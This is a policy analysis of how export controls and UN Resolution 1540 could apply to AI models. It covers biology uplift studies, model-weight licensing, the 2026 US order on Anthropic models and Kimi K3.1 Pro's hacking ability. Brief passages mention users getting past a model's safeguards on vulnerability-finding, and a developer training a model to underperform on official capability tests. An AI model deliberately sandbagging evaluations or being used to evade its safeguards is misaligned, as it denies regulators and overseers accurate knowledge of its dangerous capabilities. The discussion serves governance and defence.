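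The tacit-knowledge argument is a convincing reason not to treat a document as a weapon, but that does not make documents harmless. A good manual may be useless to a beginner and still save a trained team months of trial and error, so its danger depends on who receives it. The argument also gives governments more reason to control technical assistance, because an engineer who spends six weeks in a laboratory passes on what the manual leaves out. Licensing officers with limited time should probably worry more about training contracts and visiting experts than about manuscripts.

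If secrecy damages a weapons programme from within, export controls help by making the programme hide its purchases, as well as by restricting the items on their lists. A programme that has to hide its purchases cannot easily ask a manufacturer why a machine keeps failing, or send its staff on the manufacturer's training course.

### What gets past the controls

Controls work best against a programme that must import heavily from a few sellers. Iraq's did in the 1980s, and the controls raised its costs, delayed its purchases and sometimes blocked them. A delay helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to gather intelligence, apply diplomatic pressure or prepare a defence. Prosecution is the other clear benefit, because a licence requirement lets the authorities charge an exporter without first proving that the goods were used to make a weapon. However, the Dutch and Belgian cases came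 too late to stop the shipments.

Suppliers outside the Group have long weakened its controls. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* lists entities in China, India and Russia among the main sources of precursors and expertise for Iran's chemical programme. This list comes largely from American sanctions decisions, so it reflects what the United States detected and chose to make public. However, the GAO (1991), the audit office of the US Congress, found that some chemical-producing countries outside the Group had begun to tighten their precursor controls at the Group's urging. India has since joined the Group.

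Export controls do little to stop a government that can make what it needs. The Russian agents who poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain in 2018 used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that the Soviet Union had developed. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that it had discovered a significant quantity of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment from the former Syrian regime's programme. Inspectors found them only after the regime had fallen, more than a decade after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

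More countries are likely to reach this position as the chemical and biotechnology industries spread. Brockmann wants the Group to explain the limits of list-based controls more openly and to make more use of controls that do not depend on lists, especially for intangible transfers. Such controls would help with unlisted goods and know-how if someone notices the suspicious buyer. They would not have helped with Aum, whose suppliers were in the same country and needed no export licence.

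## Do the existing rules already cover AI?

Controls on knowledge assume that a person or company holds specific information and passes it to someone else. An AI chatbot does not fit this assumption well, because it can generate an answer that nobody has written down before, for a customer the company running it has never met. Neither Resolution 1540 nor the Australia Group's list of biological equipment mentions AI, but both cover technology in general terms, so they might still apply to it.

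On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### How much AI helps with laboratory work

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often had more biological expertise than human experts. Developers usually publish such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Their testers give the model long multi-step tasks, quiz it on concepts, and hold extended conversations with it to see whether it would make an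 attacker more skilful. The developers choose these tests themselves but also bring in outside evaluators. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues thought the models probably still lacked critical weapons skills but might soon acquire them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, has reached similar conclusions about expertise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That figure doesn't measure whether they could follow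 the instructions, which is a separate skill.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also found a large effect, on computer-based tasks. Novices worked through eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

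Results in the laboratory were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned, 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

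Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, and so did five without it. With so few successes, the margin of error is wide, running from a fall of three-quarters in the chance of success to an increase of more than two and a half times. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

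Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model. This fits the argument that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, since a video shows how a trained person's hands move. So in mid-2025, AI seems to have helped novices a lot with planning an experiment but only a little with carrying it out. But the trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it did not study trained people, who may gain more from good advice because they can act on it.

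All of these experiments tested chatbots, which run on models trained mainly on text. Biological design tools are instead trained on protein or genetic data, and they predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. Users normally need some knowledge of biology to ask these tools sensible questions and judge the results, so the tools are more likely to help a skilled team than a beginner. There is less public evidence on their misuse. One example, mentioned by Bloomfield and colleagues, is a paper in *Science* by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain that exposed weaknesses AI had created in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The paper also helped to repair them.

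### Four cases under the present definitions

The Australia Group's definitions were written for drawings, manuals and training courses, and they give different answers for different ways of supplying AI.

| Case | What is it? | Who is the exporter? | Does the public-domain exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chatbot answers a user abroad** | Technology, if the answer is specific to a listed item | Probably the company running the chatbot | Only to answers that repeat public information |
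| **A company sends weights to its foreign subsidiary** | An export, but usually of something on no list | The company | No, if the weights are confidential |
| **A customer abroad pays to use a design tool remotely** | The tool stays at home, but its results may be technology | The company selling access | Probably not to results made for one customer |
| **A developer releases a model's weights to everyone** | Usually something on no list | The developer, for the first upload | Yes, once anyone may pass the weights on |

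#### A chatbot answers a user abroad

Suppose a user abroad asks a chatbot how to manufacture a 50-litre fermenter and gets a detailed design. The Australia Group's definition of technology depends on the information's purpose and specificity, so it doesn't matter that a machine wrote the design. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the same argument about American law.

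The article also reports that the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it tested the models against American arms rules, which cover different items from the Group's lists. Still, the result makes it plausible that chatbots already give out some controlled biological or chemical technology.

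Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that built and runs the model, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the information. The company could be liable even if a user tricked the chatbot, because American civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent. Under the Australia Group's definition, though, an export has to leave the country. If the company ran the chatbot on a server in the user's country, the answer would not cross a border, and any export would have happened earlier, when the company sent the model there.

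Much of the information a chatbot gives is in textbooks, and the public-domain exemption covers that. The exemption is less likely to cover unpublished instructions that the model has put together from scattered sources. The Haarlem court took a similar view of Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper in its 2013 judgment, which has since been annulled. A private reply to one person also does not make information public.

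Helping someone fix a failing process over a long chatbot exchange looks more like consulting, which the Australia Group counts as technical assistance. Controls on assistance depend largely on its purpose, and the company providing the chatbot usually won't know that purpose if it never reads the conversation.

The definitions can cover a chatbot's answers, but an ordinary licensing system can't handle them. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, while the chatbot replies in seconds to someone who may be lying about their location. Just Security recommends that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and not demand a perfect record. This would be easier for the Australia Group's lists than for American controls as a whole, which range from aerospace to advanced manufacturing. A developer could reasonably build filters for about a hundred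 listed pathogens and toxins, even if some users got past the filters.

#### Weights sent to a foreign subsidiary

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and change the model. A company that emails or uploads them to a subsidiary abroad is transmitting them out of the country, and it is the exporter even though it owns the subsidiary. Confidential weights are not in the public domain.

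It is unclear whether AI model weights are a controlled item. The Australia Group defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out, and weights are closer to data that a program uses. Even if weights counted as software, they would be controlled only under an entry that mentions software. The Group's biological equipment list has one such entry, for software designed to work with listed DNA-making machines.

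Weights might instead count as technology, which has to be specific information directly associated with a listed item. A model that reliably explains how to produce a listed toxin arguably contains such information, much as an encrypted hard drive contains the documents on it. But a general chatbot's weights also hold poetry, tax law and much else, and nobody can separate out the part about toxins, so it is hard to call the whole model specific to them. The case for counting weights as technology is much stronger for a small design tool that a laboratory has trained on one listed virus.

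Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology under American law, which would make the transfer an export. Even so, the company would need a licence only if a list or a special order covered the model. A government that suspected a weapons purpose could also require a licence under a catch-all control, but it will seldom have reason to suspect a transfer to a company's own subsidiary.

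#### Paid remote access to a design tool

When a foreign customer uses a protein design tool over the internet, the program and its weights stay on the company's server. In practice, Britain generally does not treat this as an export of the software. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has likewise classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, according to the Harvard Law Review.

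The results do cross the border, and if the customer asks for a modified version of a listed toxin, the company may be exporting technology directly associated with that toxin. Otherwise the controls probably won't cover either the tool or what it produces. The lists name particular toxins and organisms, so an entirely new harmful protein might not match any entry. This gap is more serious than the uncertainty over remote access, because it would remain even if every government agreed that remote access was an export.

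Selling the program as a download would not bring it under control either, unless it fell within the entry for DNA-making machines. Even then, the Group exempts software that anyone can buy off the shelf and install without much help from the supplier. Unlike the owner of a free chatbot, a company selling remote access has its customers' names and bank details, so it can make some of the checks that a fermenter manufacturer would make.

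#### An open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most open releases qualify for the public-domain exemption because they don't restrict further sharing of the weights. A developer who forbade such sharing out of caution might therefore lose the exemption.

The first upload of a model's weights to a server abroad could need a licence if the weights were controlled, as could sending a manuscript to a foreign journal. This rarely matters, because no Australia Group list includes general-purpose weights. After the upload, the developer cannot recall the model or refuse a buyer, and Khawam argues that export controls can then work only at other points in the supply chain.

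Export controls could apply again if someone trains a released model further on confidential data about a listed pathogen and sends the new weights to a colleague abroad, because those weights are not public and are more specific than the original ones. But a person who downloads a model and uses it on their own computer is not exporting anything, even if its answers are dangerous.

### What paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 adds

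Paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw private weapons work and help with it, whether or not the work involves listed items, crosses a border or relies on public information. The ban must therefore cover someone who uses a chatbot at home, or downloads an open model, to work on a nerve agent. It must also cover a company that keeps serving a customer after learning that he is trying to make a weapon.

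The resolution does not specify how much a person must know to count as assisting. A developer who publishes model weights can be fairly sure that somebody will try to misuse them, but publishing with only that general awareness probably does not count as assisting a particular attempt. A state could go further and punish recklessness, such as releasing a model after tests had shown that it gave substantial help with biological weapons. Such a law would fit the resolution's call for "appropriate effective laws", but it would be hard to argue that paragraph 2 requires one.

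Paragraph 2 also doesn't require anyone to test a model before release, check customers or protect weights from theft. Paragraph 3 requires precautions like these, but only for related materials. A government is free to add weights that could help with these weapons to its own control list, and paragraph 3 would then require that government, but probably no other, to secure them.

### Export licences for safety tests

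Existing controls already affect the testing of AI models, though nobody intended them to. Developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons, and many of the best testers are foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these testers may need a licence to see the prompts, the model's answers or the report on them, because American controls apply to foreigners even inside the United States.

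American rules allow exports of some biological technology to Australia Group countries without a licence, which makes it easier to use many testers from allied states. The stricter rules for military data have no such exemption for biological agents. Getting permission can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests within weeks. Developers may respond by using only American testers or by testing less. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

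The American rule against knowingly supporting weapons programmes covers any service that "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. This is wider than paragraph 2 requires, and a researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might worry about breaking the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest safety testing falls outside it, but they want the government to confirm this in writing. That would be easy to do, and other countries that control assistance could do the same. The threat of liability also has some value, because it gives companies that may be exporting controlled information through their chatbots good reason to find out what the chatbots will reveal.

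### The American attempt to license weights

The United States is the only country that has directly tried to license model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. The rule also created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

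That number is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can calculate it fairly easily. But it measures the size of a training run and has nothing to do with biology. A developer would need a licence for a huge chatbot trained on no biology but not for a small design tool trained on viral genomes. The Australia Group's 20-litre limit for fermenters is also a rough measure, but a bigger fermenter can grow more of a dangerous organism.

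The entry did not cover published weights. A company that needed permission to send a secret model to one customer in some countries could therefore publish the same model to the whole world without asking. This followed from how American export law generally treats published information, but politics also played a part. According to another article on Just Security, one reason was the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill on AI. The article argues that controls on open models would be easy to evade and would weaken American influence.

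Free speech is another difficulty. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system protect speech in case they do. Since the Australia Group's controls on technology are subject to national law, a court ruling that weights are speech could also limit what the United States does under the Group's lists.

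In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. The rule's entry for model weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau removed it along with most of the rest of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No general control on weights has replaced it.

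#### The order of June 2026

With no entry for weights to rely on, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company now needed a licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, much as a government does under the Australia Group's catch-all control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

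The government was concerned about cybersecurity because someone had found a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with finding flaws in software. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered nearly all foreigners. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it "standardless".

Harvard Law Review doubts that the department had the power to restrict foreigners in the United States in this way. The department's rules require a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone does not count as a release. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can use distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But people can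 also reconstruct source code, with effort, from the finished program a computer runs, and American rules do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

By the end of June the department had let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI released a new model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. That list was secret and nobody could apply to join it, the law firm Steptoe noted. The episode shows that a government can stop foreign access to a model within hours, at least when one company controls it. But it is a poor precedent for the Australia Group, because the Group's Guidelines ask for "persuasive" information about a particular buyer or use.

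#### The rule of November 2026

The rule that removed the entry for weights also added a control on remote computing. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies avoiding limits on chip sales by renting the same chips abroad.

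This rule deals with remote access more cleverly than the June order did. It controls the shipment of the chips and makes the licence depend on who will use them, so it does not have to treat renting a computer as an export. It may slow some companies' efforts to train powerful models, but it does not restrict finished models or design tools small enough to run on ordinary machines. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

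### Proposals to adapt the existing rules

Australia Group members discussed AI at their June 2026 plenary. The chair's statement announced no new controls on models or design tools and did not address whether the current definitions cover them.

Work on Resolution 1540 is at a similar stage. The University of Warwick launched the 1540 TechHorizon project in London in September 2025, in partnership with the UN's disarmament office. The project brings AI researchers together with officials and export control specialists, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. It is also looking for ways AI could help governments carry out the resolution. Its June 2026 symposium was meant to prepare a special issue of an academic journal and a policy report, according to the University of Warwick's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 TechHorizon Symposium*.

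Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening the resolution itself to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines for governments. She is right that an autonomous system specially designed to deliver one of these weapons already counts as a means of delivery. But she misreads the resolution when she suggests that it excludes dual-use technology because its provisions concern only items with a weapons purpose. Related materials include technology that *could* be used for the weapons, provided that a treaty, an arrangement or a national list covers it. The gap for AI comes from the lists, which governments can change without going back to the Security Council.

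Punzi also treats generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction in its own right, partly because of disinformation. Extending the resolution to cover this would take it far from its subject and make agreement much harder. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, focuses on armed drones and other AI-enabled weapons, and concludes that the Council should either amend Resolution 1540 or adopt a new one. She is right that the resolution does not cover such weapons unless they are meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological ones. But this is a case for a separate agreement on drones, and her study deliberately leaves aside the help AI might give someone making a pathogen.

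The Australia Group could act much sooner by publishing a note stating that information counts as technology regardless of who or what wrote it, and that the company running a hosted model is normally the exporter. It could also add design tools trained on data about listed pathogens to the items that need no licence but that governments should warn industry about, such as small fermenters. This would give the tools' developers a reason to ask who their customers are while members work out whether such tools can be defined well enough to license.

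## What would a resolution like 1540 have to say about AI?

Even a generous reading of the existing rules leaves large gaps. Most obviously, neither Resolution 1540 nor the Australia Group covers cyberattacks. If the Security Council wrote a separate resolution on hazardous AI capabilities, the quickest way to draft it would be to take the text of Resolution 1540 and replace the weapons with those capabilities. A hazardous capability here means an AI system's ability to give substantial help towards mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack.

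Paragraph 2 cannot be applied directly to AI models. A private person has no good reason to own a chemical weapon, so states can ban possession. But a model that could help an attacker grow a virus can also help a hospital laboratory find out why its cultures keep dying. It makes more sense to treat the attack as the equivalent of the weapon, and the model as the equivalent of related materials, which governments must control but do not have to outlaw. Most of the resolution's duties then have an AI equivalent.

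| Duty in Resolution 1540 | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| **Give no support** (paragraph 1) | Governments give no models, computing power or expert help to groups attempting mass harm | Yes |
| **Criminal law** (2) | Using AI to attempt such harm is a crime, and so is knowingly helping | Yes for use and assistance; a ban on possessing models breaks |
| **Account for and protect items** (3(a) and (b)) | Developers guard the weights of listed models and record who can copy them | Yes, until the weights are public |
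| **Stop trafficking** (3(c)) | Police investigate sales of stolen weights and of access under false names | Partly; customs officers have nothing to inspect |
| **Check end users** (3(d)) | Companies verify customers who want the riskiest functions | Yes for hosted models; breaks for downloads |
| **License exports** (3(d)) | Developers need a licence to send listed weights to a recipient abroad | Yes for a known recipient; breaks for open releases and single chatbot answers |
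| **Develop control lists** (6) | Governments list dangerous capabilities, with a test for each | Breaks unless someone can measure the capabilities |
| **Help other states** (7) | Richer states offer legal advice, access to model tests and money for defences | Yes, and it matters more |

Of the duties that would carry over to AI, the duty to secure materials needs the most rewriting. A chemical plant with good records can detect a missing drum, but a stock-take would not reveal that someone had copied model weights, because the original stays in place. Accounting for weights would have to mean recording who can open the files and how much data leaves the network. A single failure would also be more serious than the loss of a drum, because models, as Nicolini observes, can spread worldwide at minimal cost.

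A company could limit customer checks by reserving its most detailed help with listed pathogens for laboratories it has verified, since investigating everyone who uses a general chatbot would be unreasonable. Assistance to poorer states could be more popular under an AI resolution than it has been under Resolution 1540, because every country has hospitals and power companies that need protection from hackers.

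### A model, a capability or an amount of computing?

Export control lists work because an official can check a fermenter's volume or a chemical's formula. A list for AI could name particular models, set a limit on the computing used in training, or describe what a model can do.

Naming specific models is the clearest method but the least useful, because a developer can release a new version within months, and anyone with the weights can modify an old one until it is arguably a different product. Naming would work better in an emergency order about one company's model than in a permanent list.

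A computing limit is easy to apply, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets much cheaper. A computing limit therefore suits rules aimed at the leading developers, who do the largest training runs. A rule aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, must also cover the smaller and cheaper models that gain that ability over time.

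Suppose a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to acquire some dangerous skill this year, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be enough, a thirtieth of the original amount, and a limit still set at 10<sup>26</sup> would miss models that have the skill. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies whose models are harmless.

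A model's measured capability comes closest to what the Council would care about, and governments can already do some of the measuring. In July 2026 the American and British government testing bodies jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software flaw and scores whether the model can turn it into a complete working attack.

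A model's test score is harder to write into law than a volume in litres. The score depends on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how skilfully the testers prompt it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official test. For biology, the test questions may themselves be sensitive, so governments could not publish the most important part of the list. Most states have nobody who can run such tests, so they would have to trust the results of the few that do.

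China is trying to define controlled AI technology by its function. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. This is the right kind of definition, but any good coding model can write some malicious code, so officials still need a test for which models do it well enough to warrant control.

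The best entry would probably combine two of these methods. A developer would have to test any model trained with a large amount of computing or on data about listed pathogens, and whether the controls apply would depend on the test result. This would spare most developers any paperwork and still catch a small design tool trained on viral genomes.

Agreeing on the wording could take a very long time. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than a decade and still have no agreed definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how they argued in 2025 about whether to include the word "lethal". India, Japan and Singapore also wanted the definition to require that a weapon be able to identify, select and engage targets, while others thought the word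 "identify" made it too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace these disagreements to states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out. Governments whose companies sell AI models would have just as much reason to argue over a definition based on a test score.

### Are AI companies non-state actors?

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity that is not acting under the lawful authority of any state. This definition is fairly easy to apply to chemical weapons, because no company has lawful authority to make them. But AI companies develop the most capable models openly and legally, usually in countries where they need no permission. It is unclear whether a company acts under a state's lawful authority when the state simply has no law against what the company is doing.

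If the Council copied the definition and paragraph 2 unchanged, it might order governments to stop Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI from developing products they already sell, which no sponsor would want. The drafters should instead treat developers as licensed holders, like chemical companies that may keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. A government would authorise a company to hold a listed model on condition that it protects the weights, tests new versions, reports thefts and checks customers for the riskiest uses. A company that ignored these conditions would lose its authorisation and come under the ban.

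Licensing favors large companies, because small ones often can't afford compliance departments. Governments also can't realistically license everyone who downloads an open-weight model, including students, so for these users the resolution could only prohibit harmful use.

Critics in 2004 resented that Resolution 1540 left the nuclear powers' arsenals alone. An AI resolution limited to chemical and biological weapons would largely avoid this objection, since the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions already forbid their members to make such weapons, with or without AI. No comparable treaty bans states from building hacking tools, so a resolution that covered cyberattacks would deny private groups tools that intelligence agencies keep for themselves.

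The Council could at least apply the duty to secure model weights to government laboratories. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already covers related materials whoever holds them, and a model stolen from an intelligence agency is as dangerous as one stolen from a company. The drafters would also have to decide how to treat a state-funded laboratory that publishes a model for everyone. Under the present wording of paragraph 1, publication would probably not count as support for a terrorist group, because the laboratory has not chosen the group as a recipient. If the drafters wanted to prohibit reckless publication by governments, they would have to add an explicit prohibition.

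### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's training exercises. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

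Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, gave the model the source code and a short hint, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. For comparison, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

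The released model thus failed twice as often as the one trained without removing the data. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points since K3, and removing the data lowered it by fewer than ten. A model that is good with code can apparently work out much of how to attack it. The technique may work better for biology, because a model probably does not need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses to program well or even to be useful in most laboratories. Moonshot's test covered only hacking, so it does not show whether that is true.

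Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Few developers have committed to anything so specific, and a resolution could make this commitment a general standard.

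This would be a weak standard, however, because it would let open developers publish more dangerous models whenever a closed model improved. A fixed limit would have led to a different result. If governments had barred open release of any model that solved more than half the tasks on Moonshot's test, the limit would have allowed K3 but blocked K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November, so anyone could download the model. This was about five months after the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Claude Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to reach a level comparable to Mythos 5's on these tests, although neither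 model completed the hardest range.

#### What the draft duties would have changed

Most of the duties in the table would not have affected this release. Moonshot is not a government, it was not helping with a particular attack, and after publication it had no customers to check and no secret weights to guard. A licence requirement could have mattered, but only if the resolution counted publishing weights as an export.

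Export rules can easily fail to cover the publication of AI models, and China's draft may do so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but excludes foreign access through an online interface. If publication does not count as deployment, a developer could release a model for anyone to download without permission, but would need permission to install the same model for one foreign customer. The American entry for model weights had the same gap until its removal in November.

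Controls on open-weight models would be useful between the end of training and the upload of the weights. Moonshot left about 12 days between its announcement and the promised publication date. An AI resolution would need to require developers to test a model for listed capabilities before publishing its weights, and governments would need the power to delay publication while they examine the results. Resolution 1540 has no equivalent requirement. Because this would seriously restrict open research, it should apply only above a high threshold, and governments should have a deadline to respond.

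#### What governments can do after a release

Governments could ask websites to stop offering the files, but copies would remain, and users could remove any safeguards the developer had built in.

Hardware is easier to control, at least for a while. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base. Even at half a byte each, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many people who want to use the full model therefore have to rent machines from a cloud company, which can check its customers and close accounts. But Toner warns that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

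### Lists that change once a year

The Australia Group revises its lists quickly enough for laboratory machines, which manufacturers replace slowly. A list of AI capabilities revised once a year could easily add a capability after open-weight models already had it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

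Biology provides another example. As Punzi recounts, in late 2023 OpenAI rated the risk of its models helping with weapons of mass destruction as low, meaning they gave about as much information as a search engine. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was among the developers reporting that their models often outdid human experts. A group that meets once a year would have met twice in that time.

A control list for AI should name capabilities that stay dangerous, and new models should be tested for them. An entry such as "gives a novice substantial practical help with producing a listed pathogen" would not need to change whenever a company releases a new model. Governments could decide which capabilities belong on the list and delegate the tests to a technical body that updates them during the year.

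A test also stops being useful once most new models solve nearly every task, because it can no longer separate the worrying models from the rest. Moonshot's model was already close to that point at 90.5%. Governments would therefore also need an emergency power to hold back a model while experts prepare a new test. Any such order should lapse after a few weeks unless officials can justify it with evidence. Otherwise, it could become a ban without any standard behind it.

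### Is it better to stop the spread or prepare for it?

All of this assumes that governments should try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued for this in 2025. In Toner's summary of their strategy, governments would track advanced chips to restrict where they go, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make the models less helpful to attackers.

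The strategy closely resembles Resolution 1540. Chips and model weights correspond to the resolution's "related materials", and safeguards partly serve the purpose of end-user checks. The reasoning is also similar to that behind the resolution in 2004. Some groups would try to cause mass deaths if they could, society cannot yet reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions. At that scale, denying them the means looks much safer than hoping to cope with the result.

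Toner accepts almost all of this reasoning but rejects the conclusion. Because a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, she argues, governments would have to watch more and more people to achieve less and less. She asks readers to imagine a bomb that needs a little less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable to some extent only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

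Supporters of non-proliferation can answer that AI has a physical bottleneck too. The most advanced chips come from few suppliers, and training a leading model takes an enormous number of them. Toner agrees that chip controls can limit how many organisations build the largest computing clusters, but thinks they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which is closer to the terrorist problem. So this argument holds for the first year or two after a capability first appears and gets weaker after that.

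She proposes that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", and use it to prepare for attackers who have the same tools. For cyberattacks, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

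In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They wanted adaptation to complement these limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect very capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

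Supporters of non-proliferation also have a strong reply here, which is that adaptation is slow. A hospital cannot replace its old software in four to seven months, and a vaccine factory takes even longer. Kapoor and colleagues themselves believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This should slow down some attackers, but also defenders such as water companies. A small group of attackers with no procurement rules may well adapt first.

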